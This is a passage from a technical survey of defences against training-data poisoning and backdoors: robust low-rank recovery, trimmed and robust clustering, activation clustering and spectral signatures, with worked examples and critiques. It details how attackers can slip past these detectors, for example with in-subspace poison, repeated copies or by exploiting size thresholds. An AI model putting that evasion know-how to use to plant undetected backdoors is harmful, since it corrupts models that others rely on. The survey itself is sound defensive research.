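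Random positions are a reasonable model for typing errors and faulty sensors, but an attacker chooses where to put the errors. Candès and colleagues restate a condition by Venkat Chandrasekaran and others that applies wherever the errors are. It requires the largest number of wrong entries in a column, multiplied by √(μ*r*/*N*), to be below 1/12. For a square matrix with 5,000 rows, rank 10 and μ = 1, this allows at most one wrong entry per column.

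Real data also deviate slightly from any low-rank pattern. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) relaxes the constraint so that *L* + *S* only has to be close to *X*. It proves that the error in *L* is then at most proportional to the size of the small noise, even when a fixed share of the entries is grossly wrong.

### Charging for whole rows

A poisoned example usually corrupts an entire row of a representation matrix. Xu and colleagues handle this by changing the error term. Their method, outlier pursuit, solves

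minimise ‖*L*‖∗ + λ × (sum of the lengths of the rows of *C*) subject to *X* = *L* + *C*.

The sum of unsquared row lengths is the L2,1 norm, which also appears in robust versions of clustering and nonnegative factorisation. Penalising it tends to set whole rows of *C* to zero, just as penalising the sum of absolute values tends to set single entries to zero. The non-zero rows of *C* correspond to the flagged examples. The shrinking algorithm changes only in its second step, which now shortens each row instead of shrinking each entry.

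If *m* identical corrupted rows have length ℓ, they add λ*m*ℓ to the minimised objective when placed in *C* and √*m* × ℓ when placed in *L*. They therefore stay in *C* as long as λ is below 1/√*m*, however many columns the table has. But if λ is too low, treating the clean rows as errors also lowers the objective. For *n* clean rows that are evenly spread over *r* directions with equal singular values *s*, the rows add *rs* in *L* and λ*s*√(*rn*) in *C*, so λ must exceed √(*r*/*n*). Both conditions can hold only if *m* is less than *n*/*r*, so the corrupted share of all the rows must be below 1/(*r* + 1).

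Xu and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee success when corrupted rows make up 1/(*r* + 1) or more of the data, where *r* is the rank of the clean rows. Suppose the clean rows form *r* equal groups, each along its own direction, and an attacker adds another group of the same size along a new direction. Any *r* of the *r* + 1 groups could be the clean ones, so there is no way to tell which group the attacker added. For rank 10, the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%.

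The proven guarantee is much stricter. It requires *m*/*n* to be at most 9/(121μ*r*), with λ set to 3/(7√*m*). For rank 10 and a perfectly even pattern, *m*/*n* can be at most 0.0074, so up to 0.74% of all rows can be corrupt, or 36 in a set of 5,000. If μ is 2, the limit halves. When the data also contain small noise, 1,024 replaces 121 in the condition, which lowers the 0.74% limit to 0.09%, or four rows in 5,000. The guarantee for noisy data is also loose, because it allows the error in the fitted pattern to be as large as 10√*N* times the total noise, or about 700 times for 5,000 rows.

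Many backdoor experiments fall between the guarantee and the limit. The 250 marked planes among 5,000 birds made up 4.8% of that label's rows. If the birds' representations had rank 10, the theorem would neither guarantee success at that fraction nor rule it out. A higher rank lowers both thresholds. At rank 85, the smallest number of directions that worked against one of the attacks in *SPECTRE*, the guarantee would cover four corrupted rows in 5,000 and the limit would be 1.2%.

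In simulations on 400-by-400 matrices, outlier pursuit did better than its guarantee when the corrupted rows were random, succeeding at rank 20 even with a quarter of the rows corrupted. When the corrupted rows were identical copies, it succeeded only while the rank multiplied by the corrupted share stayed below a constant, as the theory predicts. It also tolerated less noise with identical copies, separating them reliably only when the noise in each clean row was at most 0.3 times the corrupted rows' distance from the clean subspace, compared with 0.7 times for random rows. Poisoned examples that share a trigger are probably closer to identical copies than to random rows.

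Xu and colleagues tested the method on 220 images of a handwritten 1 mixed with 11 images of a handwritten 7, ranking them all by the length of their rows in *C*. All the 7s stood out, but so did two genuine 1s written in an unusual style, because the method measures departure from the common pattern and rare writing styles also depart from it. Flagging all 13 images gives 100% recall and 85% precision.

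Outlier pursuit can identify corrupted rows but, unlike principal component pursuit, cannot repair them. Every entry of a corrupted row may be wrong, so none can be relied on to reconstruct the original, and the corresponding row of *L* is usually not the clean example.

Both methods require a lot of computation for large tables. *Robust Randomized Low-Rank Approximation with Row-Wise Outlier Detection* (Tiruvan, 2025) proposes a filter that requires less computation and only one pass over the data. It compresses every row with a random projection, measures the rows' lengths, and removes those far longer than the median. Its guarantee holds only if every corrupted row is clearly longer than the longest clean one. Broken sensors may produce such rows, but the lengths of Tran and colleagues' poisoned images overlapped substantially with those of clean images.

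### Trimming the rows that fit worst

Instead of charging for errors, a method can leave the worst-fitting rows out altogether. Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, assume *n* clean rows of rank *r*, to which an attacker who knows the algorithm adds *m* rows. In principle, when there is no noise, the defender could search for *n* rows that together have rank *r*. With 400 rows, 50 of them corrupt, that means checking up to 10⁶⁴ subsets. The practical version alternates between fitting and selecting:

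1. Choose *n* of the *n* + *m* rows at random.
2. Fit a rank-*r* factorisation to the chosen rows. It consists of *r* basic rows, which all examples share, and *r* coefficients for each example.
3. Compute the residual of every row, including the rows left out of the fit.
4. Keep the *n* rows with the smallest residuals.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the set of kept rows stops changing.

Neither the fitting step nor the selection step can increase the total residual of the kept rows, so the procedure settles, though possibly on the wrong rows. Liu and colleagues state that it isn't guaranteed to find the global optimum, although random starts usually came close in their experiments.

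The five-row matrix shows how it can fail. With rank one and four rows to keep, the right answer is to leave out (0, 8), because the other four rows lie exactly on a line. Suppose the random start leaves out (−2, −2) instead. The best line through the other four rows is then nearly vertical, with these residuals:

| Row | Residual | In the fit? |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 1.81 | No |
| (−1, −1) | 0.90 | Yes |
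| (0, 8), corrupted | 0.74 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | Yes |
| (2, 2) | 1.81 | Yes |

The corrupted row fits best, so the procedure keeps it and stops. Four of the five possible starting sets include the corrupted row, and all four lead to this mistake. The remedy is to run the procedure from many random starts and choose the result with the smallest total residual, which is zero for the right answer. Ten random starts have an 89% chance of including the right one. In a large table, almost every random start contains some corrupted rows, so the procedure has to reach a good fit despite starting with them.

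### Rare clean patterns lower the limit

Leaving aside the difficulty of the search, Liu and colleagues work out exactly when the clean subspace can be recovered from data without noise. Let *M* be the largest number of clean rows that lie in any subspace of dimension *r* − 1. Exhaustive search always succeeds if

*m* + *M* < *n*.

Otherwise, an attacker can arrange the corrupted rows so that no method succeeds with a probability above one half.

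A small example shows where the condition comes from. Ten clean rows span a plane, but seven of them lie on one line, so *n* = 10, *r* = 2 and *M* = 7. The attacker adds three rows in another plane that contains the same line.

| Rows | Number | Example | In the true plane? | In the false plane? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, on the line | 7 | (4, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Clean, off the line | 3 | (2, 1, 0) | Yes | No |
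| Corrupted | 3 | (2, 0, 1) | No | Yes |

Each plane contains ten of the thirteen rows. If the attacker's rows mirror the three clean ones off the line, swapping the last two columns turns one explanation into the other, and the defender cannot tell from the matrix which plane is the true one. With only two corrupted rows, the false plane would contain nine rows and the true one ten, so a defender who knows that ten rows are clean could tell them apart. If no two clean rows were on the same line through the origin, *M* would be 1 and the defender could tolerate eight corrupted rows.

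There must be fewer corrupted rows than *n* − *M*, the number of clean rows that support the rarest direction of the pattern. Suppose that 5,000 clean images of birds include 40 taken at night, and that one direction of the representation is needed only for those 40. An attacker with 40 rows, less than 1% of the data, can then make that direction impossible to identify. Adding clean photographs raises the limit only if they were taken at night.

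This condition also explains the limit of 1/(*r* + 1) for outlier pursuit. If the clean rows are divided equally among *r* directions, *n*/*r* of them support each direction, so *m* must be less than *n*/*r*. *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery* (2018) calls the general requirement permeance, because the clean rows must permeate their subspace instead of gathering in a smaller part of it. *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers* (2019) notes that the incoherence condition of Xu and colleagues serves the same purpose.

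For noisy data, Liu and colleagues prove recovery when the total residual of the clean rows from their true subspace is smaller than the total residual that any wrong subspace of the same dimension leaves on any *n* − *m* of those rows. Taken literally, this condition can never hold once there is noise, because a very slightly tilted subspace also counts as wrong, and it fits its best *n* − *m* rows more closely than the true subspace fits all *n*. The condition is useful only if "wrong" means differing from the true subspace by more than some tolerance. It then leads to the same conclusion as the noiseless case, since missing a direction that few clean rows support adds little to the residual.

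### The test with 400 rows

Liu and colleagues tested trimmed factorisation on synthetic tables with 400 rows, 400 columns and a clean part of rank 10. Between 10 and 150 rows were corrupt. To make these rows hard to tell from clean ones, they drew them from another subspace of dimension 10 that shared half its directions with the clean subspace. They varied the assumed rank from 10 to 20 and the number of rows to keep from 210 to 250.

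Their trimming method identified every corrupted row, as long as the assumed rank was at least the true rank and the method kept no more rows than there were clean ones. The share of corrupted rows that outlier pursuit identified fell sharply once there were 20 or more. Twenty rows are 5% of the table, below the limit of 9.1% for rank 10 but well above the 0.74% that the guarantee covers. Trimming was also faster, taking less than 25 seconds for tables with up to 8,000 rows. When the researchers added a little noise to the clean rows, trimming still recovered the pattern with fewer than 120 corrupted rows, while outlier pursuit failed in most cases.

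This result shows that the search can work well even without a guarantee, but the conditions were favourable. Randomly generated clean rows have no rare patterns. With 250 clean rows, *M* is 9, so recovery is possible in principle with up to 240 corrupted rows, but the test stopped at 150.

The 100% figure also measures recall, not precision. With ten corrupted rows and 250 rows kept, the procedure leaves out 150 rows, of which 140 are clean. Deleting all 150 would give a precision of under 7%. If the data has no noise, a developer can avoid deleting the clean rows by checking the residuals, because those rows still fit perfectly. Noise makes the clean and corrupted rows harder to tell apart this way.

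The success at high assumed ranks is harder to explain. The clean and corrupted rows together span only 15 directions, so a factorisation of rank 15 or more can fit all 400 rows exactly. Every residual is then zero, and step 4 cannot distinguish corrupted rows from clean ones. The published description doesn't explain how the method still identified the corrupted rows. In the five-row example, assuming rank two instead of one would hide the wrong entry completely. Assuming too high a rank is therefore risky, since the factorisation can use each spare direction to fit a poisoned group.

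### Corruption inside the clean subspace

A corrupted row that lies in the clean subspace, like the planted row (1.5, 1.5) in the first section, leaves no residual, so neither the row-wise penalty nor trimming will remove it. An attacker who knows the subspace can place every poisoned row in it and do the damage through the labels.

Liu and colleagues therefore add a second trimming step for their application, predicting a number from each row. After recovering the subspace, they fit a linear model that predicts each row's label from its *r* coordinates in the subspace. They then drop the *m* rows with the largest prediction errors, refit the model, and repeat until the selection of rows stops changing. In their simulations, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those of an ordinary regression trained without the corrupted rows.

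They also conclude that if the clean labels contain no noise, the attacker can do nothing as long as corrupted rows are fewer than clean ones. The ten-row example contradicts this. Suppose the true label of a row in the plane is the sum of its first two coordinates, and the attacker adds three rows in the plane whose labels equal the first coordinate minus the second. On the seven rows along the line, the second coordinate is zero, so both formulas give the same label. Each formula therefore fits ten rows perfectly. As with trimming on the features, the amount of corruption that trimming on the labels can tolerate depends on rare clean patterns.

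The second step also needs labels that are visibly wrong, so it does little to protect against clean-label backdoors. If a poisoned image's representation lies in the clean subspace, both its residual and its prediction error can be small. Researchers use other methods for classifiers, whose labels are categories. Some of these methods use low-rank structure during training to limit the effect of false labels. A poisoned group that leaves no residual can still change how the rows are distributed within the subspace, for instance by adding variance along one direction.

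## Clustering when some examples are corrupted

A low-rank factorisation describes each row as a mixture of a few basic rows. Clustering describes each row more strictly, as an approximate copy of one of *k* typical rows, called centres. The standard method, k-means, chooses the centres and assigns rows to them to minimise the sum of squared distances between rows and their centres. Some detectors then treat rows far from every centre as suspect, while others look for a whole cluster of poisoned examples.

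### k-means as matrix factorisation

Bauckhage (2015), in *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization*, proves that k-means factorises the data matrix. He puts examples in columns. With one row per example, the layout in *k is the Magic Number* (2019), his identity reads

sum over all rows of ‖row − its centre‖² = ‖*X* − *ZM*‖²,

where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of *X* − *ZM*. The matrix *M* has one row per centre. The matrix *Z* has one row per example, with a 1 in the column of that example's cluster and zeros elsewhere, which is called a one-hot assignment. Multiplying a one-hot row by *M* simply copies out one centre.

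If the rows of *X* are (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), with the first two in one cluster and the third in another, then the rows of *Z* are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a fixed *Z*, the best centres are *M* = (*Z*ᵀ*Z*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ*X*. Here *Z*ᵀ*X* contains the sum of the rows in each cluster, (4, 0) and (0, 5), and *Z*ᵀ*Z* is a diagonal matrix of the cluster sizes, 2 and 1. Dividing the sums by the sizes gives (2, 0) and (0, 5), so each centre is the mean of its cluster.

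The product *ZM* has rank at most *k*, so the best rank-*k* factorisation, whose coefficients can take any value, fits the data at least as closely as k-means with *k* clusters. The looser fit of k-means can help detect corrupted rows. A corrupted row inside the clean subspace has no residual in a factorisation, but it has a large residual in a clustering if it is far from every group of clean rows.

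The usual algorithm alternates between assigning every row to its nearest centre and moving every centre to the mean of its rows. Neither step can increase the total, and there are only finitely many assignments, so the algorithm always stops, though not always at the best solution. Because the centres are means, a single adversarial row can drive them arbitrarily far from where they should be, as Brécheteau, Fischer and Levrard (2018) point out in *Robust Bregman Clustering*.

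### Adding up distances instead of their squares

Outlier pursuit limits the influence of bad rows by penalising the length of each row's error rather than the squared length. This penalty, the L2,1 norm, also works for clustering. *Divide-and-Conquer Method for L1 Norm Matrix Factorization in the Presence of Outliers* (2012) traces its use in factorisation to work by Chris Ding and others in 2006, who called it the rotationally invariant R1 norm. It is rotationally invariant because rotating the axes doesn't change the length of a residual, though it can change the sum of the residual's absolute entries.

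Minimising a sum of lengths is harder than minimising a sum of squares, but repeated weighted averaging can do it. Let *r* be the distance from a row to a candidate centre, and *s* the distance from that row to the current centre. Since (*r* − *s*)² is never negative,

*r* ≤ *r*²/(2*s*) + *s*/2,

with equality when *r* = *s*. Adding up the right-hand side over all rows gives a weighted sum of squares, plus a constant, that is never smaller than the sum of distances and equals it at the current centre. Any centre that lowers the weighted sum must therefore also lower the sum of distances. The best choice is a weighted mean, in which each row has the weight 1/(2*s*), or one divided by twice its current residual length.

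The complete method, which statisticians call iteratively reweighted least squares, has four steps:

1. Assign each row to its nearest centre.
2. Compute each row's residual length and its weight. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
3. Move each centre to the weighted mean of its rows. In matrix form, *M* = (*Z*ᵀ*WZ*)⁻¹*Z*ᵀ*WX*, where *W* is a diagonal matrix of the weights.
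4. Repeat until the centres stop moving.

For example, a cluster with the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 has a mean of 18.3, which is larger than every correct value. The value 100 lies 81.7 from this mean and gets a weight of 0.006, while the others lie 14.3 to 18.3 from it and get weights of about 0.03.

| Update | Share of the total weight held by 100 | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 16.7% | 18.3 |
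| First reweighting | 3.8% | 5.9 |
| Second reweighting | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| Third reweighting | 0.15% | 2.96 |

The centre then stays at 2.96. The sum of distances is smallest, at 104, for any centre from 2 to 3, compared with 163 at the ordinary mean. In one dimension the minimiser is the median, so it would still lie between 2 and 3 if the wrong value were a million. The final residuals also show which value is wrong, since it lies 97 from the centre and no correct value lies more than 3 away.

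### Robust nonnegative factorisation

Nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF) is more flexible than k-means because it approximates each row of the data by a weighted sum of basis rows instead of a single cluster centre. Neither the basis rows nor the weights can be negative, so NMF suits data such as pixel brightness and word counts. Ordinary NMF minimises squared error, which gives outliers a large influence, so researchers have made it robust by changing the loss, much as they have for clustering.

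Deguang Kong and others introduced a version of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) with the L2,1 norm in 2011. *Analyze the robustness of three NMF algorithms* (Zeng, Tian and Xu, 2023) gives its updates, which weight each example by one divided by the length of its residual. The factor of two makes no difference because it cancels in a weighted mean. An example's weight also cancels from the update of its own coefficients, so it affects only the basis rows, which all the examples share.

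An L1 loss works on single entries, which suits images with a few damaged pixels. Shen, Si and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via L1 Norm Regularization*, add a separate error matrix and penalise the absolute values of its entries, as principal component pursuit does. They tested the method on 1,024-pixel photographs of faces, with 50 random pixels in each turned white. Treating every non-zero entry of the error matrix as a corrupted pixel gave a precision above 90% and a recall above 50%. Detecting corrupted pixels from the residuals of ordinary NMF and principal component analysis gave poor results at every threshold they tried, probably because the corruption had distorted the fit.

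Under these losses, even a very large error keeps some influence. *Truncated Cauchy Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a loss that stops growing once an error *e* exceeds a cut-off. Entries with errors below the cut-off get a weight proportional to 1/(1 + (*e*/γ)²), where γ sets the scale of ordinary errors, and entries with errors above it get zero weight.

The table compares an error's pull on the fit, which is its weight multiplied by its size, for γ = 1 and a cut-off of 5. The last two columns give the relative reconstruction errors that Guan and colleagues measured on face images with moderate and heavy random noise (deviations of 40 and 160).

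| Loss | Measured on | Pull of errors of 1, 10 and 100 | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Entries | 1, 10, 100 | 14.8% | 47.5% |
| L2,1 | Rows | 1, 1, 1 | 16.7% | 46.1% |
| L1 | Entries | 1, 1, 1 | 13.6% | 25.4% |
| Truncated Cauchy | Entries | 0.5, 0, 0 | 13.4% | 16.9% |

The L2,1 loss was barely better than squared error under heavy noise and worse under moderate noise. When noise affects all the images, their residuals have similar lengths, so the weights are almost equal and reweighting changes little. In a student report that also used noisy face images, Zeng, Tian and Xu found squared error best on their larger dataset and L2,1 best on the smaller one. The L2,1 norm is useful when a minority of rows are bad and the rest are nearly clean. In another test, Guan and colleagues recovered clean faces from 26 photographs of one person, although sunglasses,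 scarves or other disturbances affected more than half of them. A method that weights entire rows would have had few clean rows to rely on.

A fixed cut-off can reject every value if the fit starts too far from the data. With a cut-off of 5, a fit of the six numbers that started from their mean of 18.3 would give every value a weight of zero, because even the nearest is 14.3 away. Guan and colleagues instead set the cut-off from the data on every pass. They treat the residuals below the median as normal and reject any residual more than three standard deviations from the mean of that group.

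### Where the weights have to enter

As the NMF updates illustrate, an example's weight can change the fit only through the parts of the model that examples share. In clustering, those parts are the centres.

In *A Unified Matrix Factorization Framework for Classical and Robust Clustering*, Majumdar (2025) extends Bauckhage's identity to robust clustering. He aims to replace squared error with the L2,1 norm, which he writes as L1,2. But in the October 2025 version, the printed steps for robust k-means leave the weights out of the centre update, so each centre is still the ordinary mean. The weights appear only in the assignment step, which picks the centre with the smallest weight × squared distance. A row's weight is the same for every centre, so it cannot change which centre is nearest, and the steps produce exactly the same clusters as ordinary k-means. With one cluster and the values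 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the centre would stay at 18.3.

The problem begins with the objective, where Majumdar substitutes the formula for the mean into the factorisation before changing the norm. This leaves only the assignment of rows to choose. With one cluster there is only one assignment, so no algorithm could find a better centre than 18.3. The paper's argument that the objective falls at every pass also fails, because an unweighted mean does not minimise a weighted sum of squares. Moving a centre from 3 to the mean of the six values would raise the sum of distances from 104 to 163. The remedy is to leave the centres free and update them with the weighted mean given earlier.

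Majumdar also covers fuzzy c-means, which gives each row a degree of membership in every cluster, with each row's memberships adding up to one. The method minimises the sum of squared distances between rows and cluster centres, each multiplied by the membership raised to a power above one. He equates this sum with the squared error of approximating each row by an average of the centres, weighted by its memberships. The two are equal when every membership is 0 or 1, but not in general. For example, if a row at 0 belongs equally to clusters centred at −1 and 1, and the power is 2, the fuzzy objective is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 1 = 0.5, but the approximation error is zero because the weighted average of the centres is also 0.

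The robust fuzzy version does include the weights in its centre update, but that update minimises the error of the blend, while the membership update minimises the sum of weighted distances. Alternating between them is therefore not guaranteed to lower either quantity. The paper includes no experiments that might have exposed these problems.

### Repeated errors get a centre of their own

Correct reweighting can still fail when the same error occurs many times. Suppose the data contain 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 copies of 100, and the method may use two clusters. The best fit puts one centre at 2 and the other at 100. The distances sum to 6, all from correct values. Each copy of 100 has a residual of zero, so it gets the largest possible weight. If the constant in the denominator is 0.001, that weight is 1,000, compared with about 0.25 for the values 0 and 4. Ranking the rows by residual would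 put the copies among the least suspicious.

The copies can pull a centre to themselves without being a majority. With 100 rows at each of the values 0 to 4 and 20 corrupted rows at 100, only 3.8% of the 520 rows are wrong. Placing the two centres at 2 and 100 gives a total distance of 600, while placing both among the correct values gives at least 2,220. Minimising the total distance therefore puts one centre at the corrupted group.

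With a single cluster, the 20 copies would not have had their own centre, and the L2,1 fit would have stayed among the correct values. A spare cluster is therefore as risky as a spare direction in a factorisation.

### Trimmed k-means

Trimming can help if the number of dropped rows is right. *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) describes trimmed k-means, a 1997 method that runs ordinary k-means, drops a fixed percentage of rows, choosing those farthest from their centres, recomputes each centre as the mean of its remaining rows, and repeats. Trimmed factorisation applies the same idea to subspaces. If the values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 form one cluster and one row is to be dropped, trimmed k-means removes the 100 on the first pass and moves the centre to 2.

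For the 520 rows and two clusters, the best fit depends on how many rows the method drops.

| Rows dropped | Centres of the best fit | Which rows it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 2, and 100 | Ten correct rows |
| 20 | 0.5 and 3 | All 20 copies of 100 |

If the method drops fewer rows than the corrupted group contains, the rest of that group still needs a centre, and the lowest-error solution keeps the whole group. Dropping 20 rows gives the correct clustering the lowest error, but the algorithm may not find it. If it starts with centres at 2 and 100, the copies fit perfectly, so it drops 20 correct rows at the edge of the other cluster and stops. It therefore needs several random starts, as trimmed factorisation does.

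Trimming raises the breakdown value, which is only one row in *n* for an ordinary mean. According to *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth*, a trimmed mean that drops *t* values from each end breaks down only when *t* + 1 values are bad. With 100 values and ten dropped from each end, it takes 11 bad values to break down the trimmed mean.

With several clusters, the breakdown value also depends on the clean data. *Modelling Data Dispersion Degree in Automatic Robust Estimation* (2014) summarises earlier theory that trimmed k-means has a much higher breakdown value than ordinary k-means when the data form clear clusters. Brécheteau and colleagues prove a bound on the share of adversarial rows that trimming can withstand. They point out that the bound reflects how noise and clusters that are too small can be confused.

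Suppose that 90 rows equal 0, ten rows have different values between 49 and 51, and an attacker adds two identical rows at 1,000,000. If trimmed k-means with two clusters drops ten of these 102 rows, the best fit drops all ten genuine rows near 50 and puts its second centre at 1,000,000, which gives a squared error of zero. The attacker needed only two rows, a fifth of the number the method drops. Dropping eight rows would prevent this, because at least two of the genuine rows near 50 would remain and fit both centres very badly.

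Dropping extra rows as a precaution puts small genuine clusters at risk, such as those that unusual writing styles, rare road signs or minority dialects could form. The number of dropped rows should be at least as large as the corrupted group and smaller than the smallest genuine cluster, but a developer may know neither size. Brécheteau and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for choosing both the number of dropped rows and the number of clusters from the data. They also extend trimming to other measures of distance for which the mean is still the best centre, including one suited to word counts.

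### Activation clustering

Since a coherent group of poisoned examples tends to form its own cluster, a defender can look for that cluster instead of for large residuals. Chen and colleagues do this in activation clustering, their method from 2018. It requires no examples known to be clean, and it works as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record the activations of its last hidden layer.
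3. Split the examples by label.
4. Reduce each label's activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis.
5. Run k-means with *k* = 2 on each label.
6. Decide for each label whether one of the two clusters is poisoned.

In step 3, the published pseudocode groups examples by the network's predicted label instead of their given label. The two groupings are the same where the network has fitted its training labels, and a backdoored network has usually fitted the labels of the poisoned examples.

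Chen and colleagues also tried other clustering methods, including Gaussian mixtures and DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions. They found that k-means worked best in terms of speed and accuracy.

Besides the handwritten digits of MNIST, the researchers used photographs of US traffic signs from the LISA dataset, sorted into five classes. They put an image resembling a sticky note on stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. Clustering separated all the poisoned signs from the clean ones when either 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. The researchers could not plant a working backdoor in this network by poisoning 10% or less, so the test does not cover those fractions. In the experiment with film reviews, the method split the reviews labelled "negative" into 4,798 ordinary reviews and 479 poisoned ones.

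K-means also separated poisoned from clean examples in varied classes, which might have been expected to split along their own subgroups instead. The class of warning signs includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes, traffic lights and many other designs. When the researchers poisoned it with both stop signs and speed limits, k-means put all the poisoned signs in one cluster and all the clean ones in the other. The accuracy was 99.9% for the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, which the network never had to tell apart.

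### Deciding whether a cluster is poisoned

K-means with *k* = 2 divides a class into two clusters whether the class is poisoned or clean, and the second centre almost always reduces the squared error. For the evenly spaced clean values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squared error is 10 with one centre and 2.5 with two. A large fall in the error is therefore not evidence of poisoning.

Chen and colleagues propose three tests for step 6. The simplest is based on cluster size. If the defender expects the attacker to have poisoned at most a certain share of a class, a cluster that makes up less than that share is suspect.

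Another test uses the silhouette score, which measures how clearly the clusters are separated. For each row, let *a* be its average distance to the other rows in its cluster and *b* its average distance to the rows in the other cluster. The row's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the silhouette score is the average over all rows. A value near 1 indicates two compact, distant clusters, and a value near 0 indicates overlapping clusters.

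Exclusionary reclassification is the test that requires the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster's examples. The defender then divides the number of examples that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio below one suggests poisoning, because a network that never learned the backdoor tends to classify marked stop signs as stop signs.

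The researchers applied these tests to ten classes, with and without poison.

| Measure | Poisoned classes | The same classes when clean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Reclassification ratio | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Reclassification separated poisoned classes from clean ones by a wide margin. Their silhouette ranges overlap, so a threshold of 0.12 would raise no false alarms here but would miss two of the ten poisoned classes. Cluster size barely separates the groups, with the dividing line between 29% and 30%. The 29% came from the warning signs, 30% of which were poisoned, so the size test would fail at slightly higher poison fractions. The researchers recommend reclassification, which requires training a new network for each cluster or set of clusters under test.

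A person can also inspect the clusters. The average image of a poisoned digit cluster showed a different digit from its label. For the film reviews, a topic model (a program that finds words that tend to occur together) listed "good", "fun" and the trigger word among the main words of the poisoned "negative" cluster. This check is quick only if the dataset has few labels.

The tests also rely on k-means having separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones, which is less likely when the poisoned group is small. Separating the poisoned examples reduces the average squared error by the variance they add, ε(1 − ε)Δ², where Δ is again the distance between the two means. Cutting normally distributed rows in half across their widest direction, where the standard deviation is σ, reduces the error by 2σ²/π, or 0.64σ². Suppose the poisoned rows are spread out like the clean ones and displaced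 at right angles to that direction. Then separating them reduces the error more than cutting the rows in half only if Δ is greater than 2.7σ when 10% of the class is poisoned, 3.7σ at 5%, and 8.0σ at 1%. Below these distances, k-means tends to cut the clean examples in half instead.

This may be one reason independent component analysis (ICA) worked better than principal component analysis for Chen's group. Common implementations of ICA rescale all components to equal variance, so a direction with large natural variance no longer dominates. Most of their tests also used poison fractions between 10% and 33% of the target class, where separation is easiest.

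### A size limit, and where it fails

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) applies the size test with a fixed limit. The detector reduces each class to ten dimensions with principal component analysis, runs k-means with *k* = 2, and flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. Without this limit, the detector would flag part of every clean class.

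He tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays labelled as healthy or showing pneumonia, and averaged the results over five training runs. The attack put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels near the corner of images from other classes and gave them the target label. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) formally distinguish the poisoned share of the training set from the poisoned share of the target class. If the target class originally makes up a share *q* of the training set and the attacker relabels a share *p*, the poisoned share of the class becomes *p*/(*q* + *p*), and the size limit applies to this share.

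| Dataset | Training set poisoned | Target class poisoned | Attack success rate | Recall of clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0% |

On the X-rays at 10% poisoning, the detector found between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in every run and flagged no clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at the same rate, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The attacker had added 5,000 images to a class of 5,000. If k-means separated these from the clean images, each cluster would hold half the class, and neither would fall below the 35% limit. Tamang did not check whether k-means had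 separated them. With ten equal classes and perfect separation, the limit would prevent detection once more than 5.4% of the training set was poisoned.

Raising the limit to 50% would not solve this, because a defender cannot use size to tell which of two equal halves is poisoned. Reclassification might not work either. A new network trained without the poisoned half would probably assign those images to their original classes. But a network trained without the clean half would have no unmarked images of the target class to learn from, so it would probably misclassify the clean images too, and both halves would look poisoned. In this case the defender could count the labels. The target class contained 10,000 images, while the other nine contained about 4,400 each, which would be a clear warning in a dataset that should be balanced.

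The limit can also be too high for clean data. In two of five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 1,731 and 1,499 clean images. Tamang has no explanation for the difference between runs. Each count is consistent with a single class of 5,000 images splitting unevenly, with 34.6% or 30.0% of them in the smaller cluster. Two of the ten clean classes in Chen's experiments split 30 to 70, so the 35% limit would have raised a false alarm for both. A limit of 29% would have avoided these alarms but could have missed the CIFAR-10 attack at 5%, where a third of the target class was poisoned.

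Tamang also combined the clustering result with a spectral score, which ranks examples by how far they lie along a class's direction of largest variance. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, this score was also barely better than chance, as one would expect if two equal groups lie on opposite sides of the class mean. Requiring both detectors to agree did not prevent this failure. In one run on the X-rays, the requirement reduced recall from 100% to 61.7% and could not improve precision, because clustering alone had raised no false alarms.

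## Scoring examples by directions of unusual variance

Two-means clustering tends to miss small poisoned groups. Spectral methods find the direction in which a label's representations vary most and, instead of splitting the data, score each example by how far it lies from the mean along that direction. If a poisoned group adds enough variance (ε(1 − ε)Δ²), this direction turns towards the line between the clean and poisoned means, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores.

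### The spectral-signature algorithm

Tran and colleagues start with the suspect training set and an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. Their algorithm has seven steps:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Take the examples under one label and record their representations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the mean representation from every row.
4. Compute the top singular vector *v* of the centred matrix. This is the direction, of length one, along which the rows vary most.
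5. Project each centred row onto *v* and square the result. This is the row's outlier score.
6. Remove the rows with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the upper bound.
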